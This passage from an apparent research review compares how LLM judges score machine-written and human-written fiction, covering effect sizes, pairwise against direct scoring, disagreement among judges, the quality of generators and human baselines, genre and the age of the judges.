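A ceiling on scores can raise or lower d, because it shrinks both the gap and the spread the gap is divided by. The largest d in the Reddit experiment was 1.15, for fluency, where every machine-written story got full marks. The ceiling affects the five-sentence stories less, since the judges gave the machine-written ones an average of 4.26 and the scores still varied.

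### Why pairwise results have their own column

As in the comparison of reasoning models, the share of pairs that a judge awards to one side shows how consistent its preference is, not how large. For example, a judge that rated the AI text far higher in half the pairs and slightly lower in the other half would choose the AI text only 50% of the time.

The bell-curve assumption used above would convert GPT-4o's 92.5% on *New Yorker* paragraphs into a d of about 2.0, but this isn't directly comparable to the +2.8 for five-sentence stories because the two tests are built differently. In the paragraph test, each machine-written text imitates the paragraph it is paired with, so differences in subject largely cancel out. In direct scoring, some subjects get higher scores than others, which widens the spread and lowers d. Direct scoring also allows ties, as the Llama judge's many fives show, while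 a forced choice counts even a negligible preference as a win.

### Different judges, same texts

The *New Yorker* paragraphs are the best evidence on how much judges differ, because each judge compared the same 560 pairs. The share of choices favoring the machine-written paragraph ranged from 92.5% for GPT-4o to 32.3% for o3, a difference of 60 percentage points between two models from the same company. The four general-purpose judges in the table average 67%, close to DeepSeek-R1's result but far from GPT-4o's and o3's. A panel of these four would seem to have a moderate preference for machine-written prose, but replacing one judge could change the size of that preference considerably.

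The 13 judges of the bus story had no overall preference, but their average is less precise than it appears. The published 95% interval, 46.5 to 52.3%, matches a calculation that treats about 1,170 decisions (13 judges, 30 styles and three runs) as independent. But repeating a comparison with the same model adds little new information. Counting only the 390 distinct combinations of judge and style widens the interval to roughly 44 to 54%. The six-point difference between the judges and the people is then borderline significant, so it is safer to conclude that the judges showed no excess preference for machine-written text than that they liked it less than people did.

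Judges also differ in how closely they agree with people about stories. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, three judges scored the same 200 stories, and their average correlation with human raters was 0.44 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.30 for M-Prometheus-14B and 0.25 for Selene-1-mini-8B. The last two are small open models trained specifically as judges, so such training doesn't guarantee better agreement with people about fiction.

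The judge that agrees best with people can also vary with the question. In the experiment on short Persian texts, Modarres and colleagues reported agreement as correlations, which do not measure a judge gap. On human-written texts, DeepSeek-V3 agreed best with people about originality, Llama 4 about creativity, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about fluency and elaboration. When judges were combined by majority vote, a panel of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 agreed with people more than a panel of DeepSeek, Llama 4 and Gemma 3 did on emotion (0.32 against 0.11), but less on creativity (0.31 against 0.42).

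### Different generators, same judge

The choice of generator can matter even more. In the Reddit experiment by Chhun and colleagues, StableBeluga scored HINT, one of the older systems, 1.93 points below the human writers and Llama-30B 0.66 points above them. The gap moved by 2.6 points even though the judge, human-written stories and scale were the same. Mistral's gap moved by 1.8 points across the same generators, which is as large as the entire judge gap for five-sentence stories.

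Scores differ much less among generators of similar quality. StableBeluga scored the five newer models within 0.24 points of one another. In *POEMetric*, the judge scored the five main generators 1.0 to 1.3 points below the human poets. A gap measured with one leading model is therefore a reasonable estimate for other models of the same generation, but a poor one for older or smaller models.

Experiments also seem to conflict partly because they used different models to generate the AI writing. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the human writers, the AI-written stories came from small or inexpensive models. The largest gaps in favour of AI writing come from experiments with more capable generators. *POEMetric* is an exception. Its generators included DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the judge still rated the human poets much higher.

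### Better human writers do not reliably shrink the gap

Judges' preference for machine-written text doesn't consistently weaken as the human writers become more accomplished, as it should if judges rewarded writing quality. Judges rated machine-written text far above the work of paid amateurs and, by a smaller margin, above that of randomly chosen Reddit users. They rated the work of workshop writers and published poets above the machine-written text. But *New Yorker* authors are among the most accomplished writers in any of the baselines, and three of the four judges preferred imitations to their work in most comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored GPT-5.2's stories above theirs.

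The size of that last gap is uncertain. The published error margins imply a standard deviation of roughly nine points within each source. The lead of 5.7 points is therefore an effect size (d) of about 0.6, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 1.1. This is similar to the average gap for randomly chosen Reddit stories, even though the human writers here were far more skilled. The comparison is loose because the judge, generators, rubric and story length differed.

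None of the thirteen experiments had the same judge score amateur, student, professional and machine-written stories on the same prompts. Only that kind of comparison could separate the effect of writing quality from these other differences.

### Genre and scoring method

Poetry looks like the exception among genres, but only one poetry experiment has a measurable judge gap, and the choice of Gemini as judge may explain its result as much as the genre does. Gemini's gap was −1.20, which corresponds to a d of about −1.9 if its scores had the same standard deviation in the full experiment as in the pilot (0.63).

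The scoring method also seems to matter. In most experiments since GPT-4 that used direct scoring, judges favoured the machine-written texts, while the pairwise experiments are split. However, two of the pairwise experiments used weak generators, and a third asked which text better matched a style. None of these thirteen experiments used both methods on the same human-written and machine-written fiction.

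Modarres and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 score 200 Persian texts directly and also compare each text with another chosen at random from the same topic. Half the texts were machine-written, so many of these pairs must have set a person against a model, but the paper doesn't report how often the judges chose the model. The verdicts depended heavily on which reference text the judge received, and the researchers found the comparisons less reliable overall than direct scoring. For creativity, the correlation with people's preferences was only 0.13 to 0.19.

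Smaller changes of method also alter the scores. When the researchers kept the texts and criteria the same but asked Claude all the questions together instead of one at a time, its new scores correlated with its old ones at 0.60 for fluency and 0.54 for elaboration. DeepSeek's originality scores correlated at 0.67 between the two formats. If a judge's ranking shifts this much with the layout of the prompt, two studies can easily report different gaps for the same model.

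### The age of the judges

Most of the judges in the table date from 2022 to mid-2025. GPT-5.5 is the only one from 2026, and no people rated the stories it compared. Among the experiments that also had human raters, the newest judges are 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the poetry experiment and Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 13 judges of the bus story. Haverals and Martin ran the bus story experiment between April and June 2025.

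The judge and generator also often differ in age. Tutone and colleagues used generators from late 2025, but their judge, Llama 3.3, was about a year older. The Persian experiment did the opposite, using GPT-5 as one of its judges and GPT-3.5 as its only generator. A leaderboard in 2026 would normally pair a recent judge with recent generators, and there is little evidence about that combination.

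Newer judges may favour machine-written text less, but the evidence is inconsistent. OpenAI's o3 preferred the *New Yorker* authors, while the older GPT-4o and o1 did not, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 favoured its own short stories much less than GPT-3.5 favoured its own. But Claude Sonnet 4, which is newer than both o3 and Sonnet 3.7, scored GPT-5.2's stories above those from the *New Yorker*.
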